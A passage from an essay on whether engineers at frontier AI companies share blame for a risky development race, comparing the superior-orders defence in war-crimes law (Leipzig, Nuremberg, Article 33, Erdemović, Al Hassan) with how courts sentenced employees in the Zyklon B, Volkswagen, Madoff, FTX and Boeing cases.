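One difference does favour the engineer. A soldier in battle knows he is killing people, while she adds a little to a risk that may never cause harm, and the models she works on are useful in the meantime. McMahan's argument implies that she can't make a wrongful project right by leaving the decision to her leaders, but it doesn't show that the project is wrongful.

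### Does blaming staff let leaders off?

Blaming subordinates can spare their leaders. After guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American military prison in Iraq, courts martial convicted eleven enlisted soldiers, but no senior officer or official went to prison. Executives at an AI company might likewise be content for the public to argue about whether engineers are evil.

When Arendt wrote that "where all are guilty, no one is", she was criticising the idea of collective guilt, not the blaming of subordinates. Her examples included the Germans' confessions of guilt and the reaction to Rolf Hochhuth's play *The Deputy*, which accused Pope Pius XII of keeping silent during the murder of the Jews. Some critics replied that the play accused all of Christianity, or even the whole human race. Arendt thought they would rather condemn everyone than blame one man in high office.

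Hannah Arendt thought that subordinates could be guilty as well as the people at the top. In most criminal organisations, she wrote, "the small cogs are actually committing the big crimes". She asked for precision about who had done what, and thought it as wrong to feel guilty without having done anything specific as to feel innocent when one is guilty. At an AI company, precision would mean saying that a particular executive approved a release after reading a particular report, or that a particular researcher left a bad test result out of it.

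Critics cannot easily use Arendt's idea of political responsibility to hold a company's whole staff responsible for the race. Herzog's *Hannah Arendt's Concept of Responsibility* explains that this responsibility comes from belonging to a group, such as a nation, that a person cannot leave by choice. An employee can resign, so any blame she bears is for what she has done at the company, which may include choosing to stay.

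Some recent criticism blames a company without mentioning its staff. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports part of this charge. He takes AI that improves AI to be the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it would lose to its rivals without it.

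A statement of this kind is useful to an investor or a legislator, who mostly needs to know whether the company is safe. But it does not identify which people are to blame, and if critics go no further, the directors can shift the blame to the company as easily as the engineers can. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to halt. Responsibility for that decision can be assigned more exactly, because under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A researcher who joined in July had no part in that decision. She might still be to blame for something else, such as helping to build self-improving AI that she believes nobody can control.

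### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that when several people bring about a harm together, each of them can be fully responsible for it, and the involvement of the others does not in itself make anyone less responsible. People who fear that blaming staff lets leaders off may be making the assumption he rejected, that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so any blame given to the engineers leaves less for the chief executive.

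Suppose a woman releases the brake of a lorry parked above a crowded beach, knowing that people will die, and they do. Now suppose the brake is stiff and she needs a friend's help to release it. Each of them knows what will happen, intends it and could refuse. If blame depends on knowledge, intention and the ability to refuse, the presence of a second person is no reason to halve each one's blame. Otherwise a murderer could reduce his guilt to almost nothing by recruiting enough accomplices.

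Unlike responsibility, some things come in fixed amounts. If a court awards a million dollars in damages, one defendant may have to pay less because another pays more. Prosecutors and journalists have limited time, so they can't spend the same hours on both engineers and executives. Critics who want to change what a company does therefore have a practical reason to concentrate on its leaders, but this doesn't make the engineers any less responsible.

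Zimmerman's argument doesn't imply that an engineer is as much to blame as her chief executive. The two people at the brake had the same knowledge and the same control over what happened, which is rarely true of an engineer and an executive. If she is much less to blame, it is because she knew less or could do less about it, not because she had thousands of colleagues.

It is harder to say what an engineer is responsible for. If either person at the brake had not done what they did, nobody would have died. The engineer might reply that her work only finished a model a day sooner, so she is fully responsible for that day but not for a disaster that would have happened without her. Whether or not that reply succeeds, it does not reduce the blame of the executive who decided to train the model.

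## When has "I was following orders" excused anyone?

An engineer might accept that having thousands of colleagues does not reduce her blame, but still say that her manager told her to do the work. Soldiers have pleaded superior orders for more than five centuries. In 1474 Peter von Hagenbach, who governed the Upper Rhine for the Duke of Burgundy, defended himself against charges of murder and rape by saying that he had no right to question his orders. His judges sentenced him to death, according to *Obeying Restraints* (2011), a study of the plea in international law.

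Courts have usually rejected the plea since then. Most defendants who succeeded could show that the law was unclear or that they had good reason to trust the order.

### When only commanders answered

The jurist Lassa Oppenheim accepted the cog defence in full in his 1906 treatise on international law, writing that soldiers who break the laws of war on orders "may not be punished, for the commanders are alone responsible". Charles Garraway, a former British army lawyer, explains in Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) that armies regarded soldiers as tools, so holding a soldier responsible for obeying orders would have seemed as ridiculous as holding a gun responsible for being fired.

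The rule was never as settled as Oppenheim made it sound. According to Vallini's *Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders* (2026), it had no firm basis in national law, and other scholars soon criticised it. In 1900 a court in the Cape Colony had acquitted a soldier who shot a civilian on his officer's command, but only because the order was not so plainly illegal that he should have known better.

After the First World War, Germany's supreme court in Leipzig tried a number of Germans for war crimes, including two cases about hospital ships. On 4 June 1921 it acquitted Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had sunk the *Dover Castle*, because he had to obey his superiors, according to a Reuters report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. The German admiralty had told its captains that the Allies were misusing hospital ships, and Neumann had believed it. Britain's Attorney General, Gordon Hewart,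 told the House of Commons that following orders was a defence to such a charge in German law but not in English law (Hansard, 1921).

The same court reached a different result six weeks later. In June 1918 a German submarine had torpedoed the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, and then fired on the survivors in the lifeboats. Papers Past's *WAR CRIMINALS* puts the death toll at 234 of the 258 people on board. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, escaped trial, so the court tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt.

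The judges accepted that subordinates need not question their orders and can normally assume they are lawful. But they held that nobody could assume this when everyone, including the accused, knew the order to be "without any doubt whatever against the law". The submarine's crew had stopped the boats and questioned the people in them, so the two officers knew they were firing on defenceless people and should have refused. The court was still lenient, convicting them of manslaughter instead of murder and giving them four years each, because it found they had fired "on the impulse of the moment", according to The New York Times' *4 YEARS FOR SINKING A HOSPITAL SHIP* (1921). Both men soon escaped from prison, Dithmar by climbing the wall to a waiting car after someone had bribed his warder.

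Neumann and the two officers had all obeyed orders. The court judged them differently because Neumann had some reason to think his order lawful and the officers had none.

### Nuremberg and "moral choice"

Allied lawyers at first took a similar line during the Second World War. In 1941 one of their committees concluded that orders could be a defence unless they were "blatantly illegal". In 1943 the scholar Edwin Dickinson warned that if each subordinate could pass the blame upwards, the only war criminals left to punish would be Hitler and Tojo, Japan's prime minister. In 1945 the Soviet negotiator, Iona Nikitchenko, asked whether major criminals could properly be described as carrying out a superior's order. The Allies then dropped any mention of a defence from their draft. Under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could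 treat them as grounds for a lighter sentence.

Alfred Jodl, who headed the operations staff of the German armed forces, told the Nuremberg tribunal that he had followed Hitler's orders. The judges did not accept this as an excuse, or even as a reason to reduce his sentence, and he was hanged in October 1946.

Over the next three years, American tribunals applied much the same rule to less senior defendants and found it harder to use. In the Hostage case, against German generals who had served in south-eastern Europe, the judges said that a subordinate who did not know an order was illegal, and could not reasonably have known, lacked the intent that a crime requires. In the High Command case, the tribunal declined to convict field commanders for using prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on that practice was unclear and the orders were therefore not obviously criminal.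 These rulings came close to allowing orders as a defence again for defendants who had no good reason to know the orders were illegal.

In 1947 the United Nations asked its legal experts to state what Nuremberg had established. They did so in the International Law Commission's *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950). Under Principle IV, a person who acts on orders remains responsible if "a moral choice was in fact possible" for him.

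The phrase "moral choice" directs attention to what the person could really have done, which is surely a better question than whether someone gave an order. But the phrase is vague. A soldier who would face a firing squad for refusing may have no moral choice, but it is unclear whether the same is true of one who would face a year in prison or the contempt of his unit. The phrase also fits cases of threat much better than cases of ignorance, since a man who has no idea that his order is illegal doesn't experience a choice at all.

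Governments did not adopt the test. In *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* (1999), Garraway describes how they also rejected a Red Cross text in 1949, at the conference that produced the Geneva Conventions, and failed to agree on another in 1977. When the United Nations set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, it returned to the wording of Article 8.

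### The black flag

National courts still had to decide when a soldier should have recognised an order as criminal. On 29 October 1956 Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab citizens of Israel at the village of Kafr Qassem. Most of the victims were coming home from work and had not heard that the army had brought the curfew forward that day. The policemen's commander had told them to shoot anyone out after it began. An Israeli military court convicted several of the policemen and said that the illegality of such an order should fly above it like a black flag, as a warning.

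The District Court of Jerusalem repeated the image when it convicted Eichmann in 1961. The image describes a manifestly unlawful order, one that any ordinary person would recognise as illegal, such as an order to shoot villagers on their way home.

In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Arendt argued that the black flag test works only if a criminal order stands out against a background of lawful ones. In Nazi Germany murder was state policy, so an order *not* to kill would have been the one that stood out as unlawful. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, tried to stop the killing of Jews late in the war, Eichmann obstructed him as far as he dared because he thought Hitler wanted it to continue.

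A court can reply that international law applies whatever a state's own laws permit. That gives the judges grounds to convict, but it doesn't show that the defendant could have recognised the order as unlawful. Arendt did not want Eichmann acquitted, but she objected that when everyone around a person treats a crime as normal, only his own judgement can warn him.

Ceccaroni (2026), in *Neither Heroes nor Perpetrators*, raises a related problem about refusing. Ordinary military law assumes that a soldier who objects to an order can appeal to someone higher up. If the whole chain of command is involved in the crime, he has nobody to appeal to, and a law that expects him to refuse may demand heroism.

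### What counts as being forced

The case of Dražen Erdemović tested how much heroism a court will demand. In July 1995, as a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, he was part of a firing squad that shot hundreds of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. He said that he refused at first and that his commander told him to stand with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He estimated that he killed about seventy people.

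Erdemović could not use his orders as a defence before the Yugoslavia tribunal, but he could plead duress, meaning that a threat had forced him to act. In 1997 the appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress can lower the sentence of a soldier who kills innocent people but can never clear him. The tribunal later cut his sentence from ten years to five.

Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenting judges, thought the law should not require a man to give up his life when his death would save nobody. He also separated duress from orders. He wrote that a soldier must refuse a plainly illegal order. If the commander then repeats the order with a threat to kill him, the soldier's excuse comes from the threat, and the order "lose[s] any legal relevance".

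The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, has a more generous rule under which duress can be a complete defence even to killing, though the conditions are strict. Armed Groups and International Law's *Al Hassan Symposium* (2025) explains that the defendant or someone else must face an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and that the defendant must respond in a necessary and reasonable way without doing greater harm than he is trying to avoid. People who voluntarily put themselves in a position where others could coerce them lose the defence.

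### Orders that guide and orders that coerce

Vallini, who teaches criminal law at the University of Pisa, distinguishes two ways in which orders affect subordinates. A guiding order tells a subordinate how to understand the situation and what the right thing to do is. A coercive order makes him comply, through fear of the consequences of refusing or through a trained habit of instant obedience. Most orders both guide and coerce to some degree.

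The order does not make a criminal act right in either case. If obeying an order made a soldier's act lawful, a woman who fought off a soldier ordered to assault her would be breaking the law, and she could not claim compensation for what he did. So an order can at most excuse the act, and it can excuse only the subordinate. The commander who gave the order remains liable.

A guiding order can mislead someone about the facts. Vallini gives the example of a pilot who bombs what his superior has described as a weapons depot and has no way to discover that the site is full of civilians. The pilot has a strong excuse because he doesn't know he is bombing civilians. More often, the subordinate knows the facts, but the order persuades him that the act is allowed. Judges have to be much warier of that excuse, since otherwise a commander could give his subordinates an excuse for any atrocity by confidently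 telling them it was allowed.

Vallini is equally strict about coercion. He doesn't count the ordinary, proportionate punishment for disobedience as duress, because every soldier faces it. He makes some allowance for instinctive obedience, because armies drill soldiers to act on command without thinking and often give them neither the time nor the authority to check an order. But he thinks this excuse has to end once the soldier actually knows the act is criminal, because that knowledge gives him a reason to resist.

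### Article 33 and its first use

The governments that set up the International Criminal Court finally agreed on a rule in 1998. Under Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, orders do not relieve anyone of responsibility unless three things are all true:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

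Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. Even there, Garraway expects it to apply rarely. His example is a private whose army issues him bullets that expand in the body, which the laws of war forbid. Few privates could identify such bullets, and the real wrong is issuing them.

Garraway also considers a civil servant who carries out criminal instructions because he would lose his job if he refused. In Garraway's view, the man has no defence under Article 33, because the risk of dismissal does not legally compel him to obey.

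The court first discussed the article in June 2024, in its judgment on Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, Mali, when the armed group Ansar Dine controlled the city in 2012. The judges could have rejected his plea simply because his lawyers had offered nothing to support it, but they interpreted the article anyway. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign ministry, complains in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* that they gave it three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment and got the court off to "a rocky start".

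By considering the plea at all, the judges implied that an armed group, like a state, can give binding orders. Langmack agrees with this part of the ruling, because someone under Ansar Dine's control faced severe punishment for disobedience whether or not the court in The Hague recognised the group's laws.

Langmack objects to the judges' view that only a person who commits a crime can use the defence, not one who helps with it. On that reading, a soldier ordered to shoot might have an excuse, but a soldier ordered to arrange the lorries could not, even though he is further from the crime and may find it harder to notice. The judges relied on the word "committed" in the article, but Langmack points out that the same treaty uses the word much more broadly elsewhere, such as in the rules on arrest warrants. Ceccaroni and Vallini also find the result paradoxical. Vallini suggests that the judges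 may have been thinking of a subordinate who receives a lawful order, such as to deliver weapons, and carries it out in a way that helps someone else's crime.

The judges also said that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the act is also a crime against humanity. Langmack replies that some crimes against humanity are far from obvious. For example, it can take careful legal work to settle whether a detention breaks fundamental rules of international law. Ceccaroni objects that the court now decides the matter by how the crime is classified, when it should ask whether the person could see that the act was criminal.

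A majority of the judges convicted Al Hassan on some of the charges. Judge Antoine Mindua would have acquitted him because of duress and mistake of law, according to WIGJ's *Al Hassan Trial Judgment Reinforces Concerns Over Judicial Deliberations* (2024). At the sentencing hearing, his lawyers called him "une petite sardine", a small fish. The prosecutor pointed to a video of Al Hassan whipping people in public and answered that he was "not simply following orders", as Justice Info's *Sentencing Al Hassan, and his judges* reports.

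### Is Article 33 a retreat from Nuremberg?

Several lawyers thought that Article 33 weakened the rule established in 1945. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar who wrote the standard book on the subject, held that obedience should never be a defence in itself and should matter only as evidence of duress or a mistake. Cassese and the jurist Paola Gaeta argued that the article departs from customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. The Nuremberg Charter and the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals all exclude the defence, which supports their argument. *A Critical Appraisal of the Statute of the International Criminal Court* reaches the same conclusion and calls for a review.

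Garraway replies that the Allies wrote the Nuremberg rule for men at the top of a government, who could hardly claim to have misunderstood what they were doing, whereas a permanent court may also have to try a corporal. He doubts that any case decided under the Nuremberg wording would have ended differently under Article 33, including that of Erdemović, who knew that his order was criminal. Garraway was on the British delegation that negotiated the treaty, so he is defending his own side's work, but he has support. Vallini and Ceccaroni both think the Nuremberg judges assumed that nobody could have failed to see that the defendants' acts were criminal. A large Red Cross study of state practice found too little agreement to establish a customary rule that applies regardless of what the soldier knew.

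The critics are right about the text. Under Article 8, a soldier who made an honest and reasonable mistake about the law could hope only for a lighter sentence, while under Article 33 he can go free. But the judges in the Hostage case had already said they would protect such a man, so Article 33 departs less from what courts did than from the Charter's text. In Langmack's less flattering account of the compromise, the United States and others wanted to protect their own soldiers, and their opponents got the ban on the defence for genocide and crimes against humanity in return.

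### An engineer told to speed up a training run

Suppose a manager at a frontier AI company tells an engineer to find a way to finish a training run two weeks early. The engineer thinks the company is already moving too fast, but she does it. Could she use Article 33 as a defence, if it applied to her?

An AI company employee would fail the defence's first condition, that she was legally obliged to obey. Her contract may require her to follow reasonable instructions, but she can resign, and no court will punish her for leaving. The judges in Al Hassan's case accepted that a civilian organisation can qualify, but only if its hierarchy resembles an army's. She is closer to Garraway's civil servant, who had no defence.

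But she doesn't need one, because the instruction is normally lawful. The plea of superior orders is an answer to a criminal charge, and speeding up a training run is not a crime. If her manager told her to forge a document for a regulator, she could face a charge, and a domestic court would judge her by the ordinary rules for employees who break the law for their company.

So a critic can't condemn the engineer by saying that Nuremberg settled the question of following orders. But the engineer may still have done wrong even if she broke no law. The doctrine offers reasons, developed over a century of hard cases, for accepting or rejecting obedience as an excuse, and those reasons also apply outside court.

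One of them is real choice. Erdemović said he would have died if he had refused, and three of five judges still would not clear him. The engineer risks her salary, her shares and perhaps her visa. Those losses can be serious enough to lessen her blame, but they are much less severe than the threats that count as duress. She also chose to join, and if she already believed the company was reckless, she helped create the pressure she is under.

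An instruction to finish early is not plainly wrong, because careful people disagree about how dangerous the next model will be, and the same instruction would be harmless at a firm that makes accounting software. She therefore has a better excuse than the officers who fired on the lifeboats. But Arendt's objection also applies to her, because when everyone is hurrying, an instruction to hurry seems normal and an instruction to slow down seems odd. If an instruction seems fine to her, that is weak evidence that it is fine. This does not imply that an AI company resembles a criminal state.

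Her manager's instruction is also much more likely to guide her than to coerce her. Vallini notes that guiding orders strengthen people's belief that they are acting for the greater good. An engineer who hears every week that a less careful rival will win may come to think that moving fast is the cautious choice. If she trusts her leaders' account of the risks and has no good reason to doubt it, she is a little like the pilot who trusted his briefing. Unlike him, she has the education to question what she hears and usually has time to think it over, so she can't claim that she obeyed by instinct.

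The excuse is weakest for someone who knows better. The Leipzig judges let subordinates rely on their superiors only until that point, and the same limit seems fair here. An engineer who privately believes that a training run could end in disaster can't excuse her part in it by pointing to her manager's confidence, because she doesn't share it. If she is only uneasy, she can ask what testing the company will drop to save the two weeks, and once she has heard the answer, she is relying on her own judgement as well as her manager's.

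## How have courts treated employees who did wrong for their company?

Company employees can't say, as soldiers can, that the law obliged them to obey, but they still tell courts that the boss decided and they only did the work. The best tests of this defence are cases in which courts judged people of several ranks for the same wrong, because comparing them makes it easier to see how rank, knowledge and influence affected the judgments.

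### The owner, the deputy and the technician

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm. The firm supplied Zyklon B, a poison gas made to kill vermin. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy and Joachim Drosihn was the senior gassing technician. Prosecutors charged all three with supplying the gas while knowing what it was used for. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947).

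Several of Tesch's staff testified that he knew the gas was being used to kill people. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said he had seen a travel report in which Tesch described advising German officers to kill Jews with the gas. A stenographer said that Tesch had told her in 1942 about the killings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

No witness or document directly showed that Weinbacher knew. Prosecutors argued that he must have known, because he ran the firm for about 200 days a year while Tesch travelled and could read all its books. In a statement held by The National Archives, Tesch said that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher's hands. Weinbacher's lawyer replied with a version of the cog defence. He said his client was only an employee, like Sehm and the stenographer Erna Biagini, who were not being prosecuted even though they said they had known. After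 Weinbacher was convicted, the lawyer argued, again without success, that Weinbacher might have thought the use of the gas was Tesch's responsibility, and that the SS would have handed him to the Gestapo if he had refused to supply it.

By his own account, Sehm knew more than anyone proved that Weinbacher knew. He wrote down what he had read, then burned the note the next day on a friend's advice. But Weinbacher, as deputy, could cancel a delivery to Auschwitz, which a bookkeeper like Sehm could not do.

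The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, applied the same distinction to Drosihn. He stressed the technician's subordinate position and asked whether there was any evidence that he could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could do neither, the judge advocate said, "no knowledge" he had of how the SS used the gas "could make him guilty".

The law report gives no reasons for the verdict. Drosihn also denied knowing about the killings, so the court may have acquitted him on either ground. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), an educational project about the concentration camp near Hamburg, says that nobody could prove he had any influence on sales. It also says that he had taught courses for the SS, which he denied at the trial, and that he later returned to the firm as a partner.

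If he did teach those courses, the judge advocate's test protected him only because of what prosecutors had charged. A man with no say over sales may be innocent of selling the gas but still bear some responsibility if he showed the SS how to handle it. Similarly, a pretraining engineer may have no influence over when her company releases a model, but she has a great deal of influence over the code she writes.

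### Volkswagen's engineers and managers

Volkswagen's engineers realised in about 2006 that their new diesel engine could not meet American pollution limits. They designed software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. James Liang, who had worked for the company since 1983, had the job of making the software recognise the tests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. He later moved to California, attended some of the meetings where colleagues lied to regulators, and helped to keep up the deception when the regulators grew suspicious.

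Liang pleaded guilty and helped prosecutors build cases against others. His lawyer said that Liang had followed orders to keep his job and support his family (Los Angeles Times, *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case*, 2017), and that he had "blindly executed a crime because of a misguided loyalty to his employer" (The Wall Street Journal, *VW Engineer Is Sentenced*, 2017).

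The judge, Sean Cox, was not persuaded, and in August 2017 he sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, more than the 36 months and $20,000 prosecutors had requested. Cox said Liang had been "too loyal" to a company that paid the rent on his five-bedroom house, according to AutoRacing1's *Former VW engineer Liang sentenced to 40 months, $200,000 fine*. He thought Liang should have given up the job and the income, and he wanted the sentence to send a message to other employees whose employers might ask them to break the law.

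Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in the United States, came before the same judge four months later. He had learned of the software only in the summer of 2015, about nine years after Liang began work on it. That August he met regulators twice, on management's instructions, and concealed the real reason for the high emissions. Cox sentenced him to seven years in prison and a $400,000 penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*.

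Schmidt got more than twice Liang's sentence for a much shorter part in the fraud, and it helped him little that he too was acting on instructions. His rank probably counted against him. A prosecutor called him "part of the decision making process", and Cox told him that he had seen a chance to "climb the corporate ladder", as Fortune (2017) reports. But Schmidt had also pleaded guilty to two offences and Liang to one, and Cox took Liang's cooperation into account. Location mattered too, because most of the others whom American prosecutors had charged by then were in Germany and out of reach, while police had caught Schmidt at Miami airport before he could fly home.

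German courts have taken longer and dealt with more senior people. In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) puts the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, got four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former head of drive electronics, got two years and seven months. The other two men received suspended sentences. Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025) reports that the highest-ranking defendant, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board, got the shortest sentence, one year and three months.

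The four men saw themselves as *Bauernopfer*, pawns sacrificed to protect more important pieces. That description hardly fit them, but they had some reason to complain that others were not on trial. Prosecutors had earlier dropped some other people's cases in return for payments, and the presiding judge said his court would probably not have dropped all of them. He also thought some witnesses had lied because they had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves.

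The most important absentee was Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015. Prosecutors allege that he knew about the software by May 2014, and he denies responsibility. In July 2025 the court provisionally terminated the case against him because, at 78, he was too ill to stand trial. It called the illness a temporary obstacle and said the case could resume if he recovered, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). It was completely open whether the case would ever end, according to dpa-AFX's *Landgericht stoppt Verfahren gegen Winterkorn vorläufig* (2025).

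In November 2026, more than eleven years after the Volkswagen diesel scandal broke, Braunschweig was on its fifth criminal trial over the affair, this one with six defendants (*Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). *VW-Dieselskandal* (Brahmann, 2026) reports that responsibility for the fraud is still unsettled.

### Madoff's programmers

Jerome O'Hara and George Perez were closer to the ordinary idea of a cog. They were programmers at the firm of Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Madoff's clients received statements listing trades that never happened. O'Hara and Perez wrote programs that produced the false records, including some meant for regulators and auditors.

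The two men also tried to stop in 2006, according to a civil complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed in 2009. They tried to delete most of the special programs, withdrew hundreds of thousands of dollars from their own accounts at the firm, and told Madoff that they would not produce any more false records. O'Hara wrote in his notes, "I won't lie any longer." Madoff told Frank DiPascali, who ran the fraudulent business day to day, to pay them whatever it took to keep them quiet. They asked for a pay rise of about 25 per cent and a bonus of about $60,000 each, and stayed at the firm. They then altered the programs so that DiPascali and others could produce the records without them.

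At their trial, the programmers' lawyers argued that their clients had known nothing of the Ponzi scheme and had written the code their bosses asked for. A jury convicted them and three colleagues in March 2014. Daniel Bonventre, the director of operations, got ten years. Annette Bongiorno and Joann Crupi, who managed client accounts, got six years each, and the programmers got two and a half each. Madoff had received 150 years in 2009.

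These sentences follow rank more closely than those in the Volkswagen case. O'Hara and Perez may well have known less than the others, and they did not design the fraud. But their brief refusal made it harder for them to claim that they had seen nothing wrong. It also undermined any claim that they had no choice, because Madoff responded by offering them money.

### FTX and the reward for cooperating

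Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced five people from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and its sister firm Alameda Research. FTX had secretly let Alameda spend billions of dollars of customers' money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded both firms, went to trial and got 25 years in prison.

Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, pleaded guilty and testified against Sam Bankman-Fried. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced her to two years in prison. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Nishad Singh, its head of engineering, both wrote software that let Alameda draw on customers' money. They also pleaded guilty and testified, and neither went to prison.

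Ryan Salame, joint chief executive of FTX's subsidiary in the Bahamas, pleaded guilty but did not testify. He got seven and a half years for breaking campaign-finance law and for his part in an unlicensed money-transfer business, although prosecutors did not charge him with stealing from customers. His offences differed from the others', so the comparison is imperfect, but rank cannot explain why Wang, a co-founder who wrote some of the crucial code, went free while Salame went to prison. Wang also got a lighter sentence than Madoff's programmers, who were far less senior in their firm and went to trial.

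Rewarding cooperation makes practical sense because it helps prosecutors convict the people at the top, but cooperation is a poor measure of how much someone was to blame at the time. Wang's testimony in 2023 did not change what he had known or done in 2021, though it may show remorse.

### Comparing the sentences

| Firm | Person and post | Knowledge | Influence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
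| Tesch & Stabenow | Bruno Tesch, owner | Staff said he knew; he denied it | Controlled sales | Death |
| | Karl Weinbacher, deputy | No direct evidence; he denied it | Controlled sales when Tesch was away | Death |
| | Joachim Drosihn, technician | Denied it | None proved over sales | Acquittal |
| Volkswagen | Martin Winterkorn, chief executive | Disputed | Ran the company | No verdict |
| | Former member of the brand's development board | Guilty of fraud | Senior to the three managers below | 1 year 3 months, suspended |
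| | Jens Hadler, head of diesel development | Guilty of fraud | Led the development of the engines | 4 years 6 months |
| | Hanno Jelden, head of drive electronics | Guilty of fraud | Led a technical department | 2 years 7 months |
| | Former department head | Guilty of fraud | Led a department | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| | Oliver Schmidt, US manager | Knew from summer 2015 | Helped plan what to tell regulators | 7 years |
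| | James Liang, engineer | Knew from about 2006 | Made the software work | 3 years 4 months, after cooperating |
| Madoff | Bernard Madoff, owner | Knew everything | Ran the fraud | 150 years |
| | Daniel Bonventre, operations director | Denied knowing of the fraud | Oversaw the firm's accounts | 10 years |
| | Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, programmers | Knew records were false; denied knowing of the Ponzi scheme | Wrote the programs | 2 years 6 months each |
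| FTX | Sam Bankman-Fried, founder | Denied intending fraud | Ran the fraud | 25 years |
| | Caroline Ellison, head of Alameda | Admitted fraud | Ran the firm that spent the money | 2 years, after cooperating |
| | Gary Wang, co-founder | Admitted fraud | Wrote some of the software | No prison, after cooperating |
| | Nishad Singh, head of engineering | Admitted fraud | Wrote some of the software | No prison, after cooperating |
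| | Ryan Salame, head of a subsidiary | Admitted other offences | Ran the subsidiary jointly | 7 years 6 months |

None of the employees in these cases escaped conviction by showing that they were following instructions. Doing so may have shortened some sentences, as Nuremberg's rule on orders allowed. The Madoff case is the best evidence for this, although the programmers' shorter sentences could equally reflect that they knew less. The judge in Liang's case treated Liang's loyalty as part of his wrongdoing.

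Lack of influence helped Drosihn, but it did not clear Liang, O'Hara or Perez, who had no more say over company policy than he did. Unlike him, they had made the tools used to deceive people. Being unable to stop a crime is a good defence for someone who took no part in it, but a much weaker one for someone who carried out part of it.

The table covers only four firms, which are included because prosecutors investigated them. It omits junior staff who were never charged, such as Sehm and the stenographers, so it probably makes punishment of junior staff look more common than it is. The courts also worked under very different laws. A British military court in 1946 could impose the death penalty, while the maximum sentence for the single offence Liang admitted was five years.

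The crimes were also clear-cut. The American and German defendants had deceived customers, investors or regulators, and the Zyklon B defendants were charged with helping with mass murder. Their sentences don't show how much blame an AI engineer deserves for lawful work.

### A pilot on trial for Boeing

Blame can also fall on a mid-level employee. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, was the only person from the company whom American prosecutors put on trial over the aircraft. He had dealt with the US aviation regulator about pilot training.

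Prosecutors said Forkner discovered in 2016 that the software worked at much lower speeds than he had told the regulator, and that he kept quiet so airlines would not have to pay for more training. He had messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers answered that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

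Prosecutors failed to prove that Forkner had committed fraud, but the verdict doesn't prove that anyone above him had. In a 2021 settlement with Boeing, the Justice Department stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. But Forkner had not created the commercial pressure to keep training short. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

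Fraud law makes this pattern likely, because prosecutors have to find a person who knowingly said something false. That tends to be whoever wrote the messages and met the regulator, as Forkner and Schmidt both did, rather than whoever set the deadline. Liability under the responsible corporate officer doctrine depends on authority instead, but the doctrine covers only certain offences. Frontier AI companies also employ people who write risk reports and answer officials' questions. If one of those companies misled a government about a model, these employees' names would be on the documents, while the executive who insisted on the release date might have put nothing in writing.

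## Can a job make it right to do what would otherwise be wrong?

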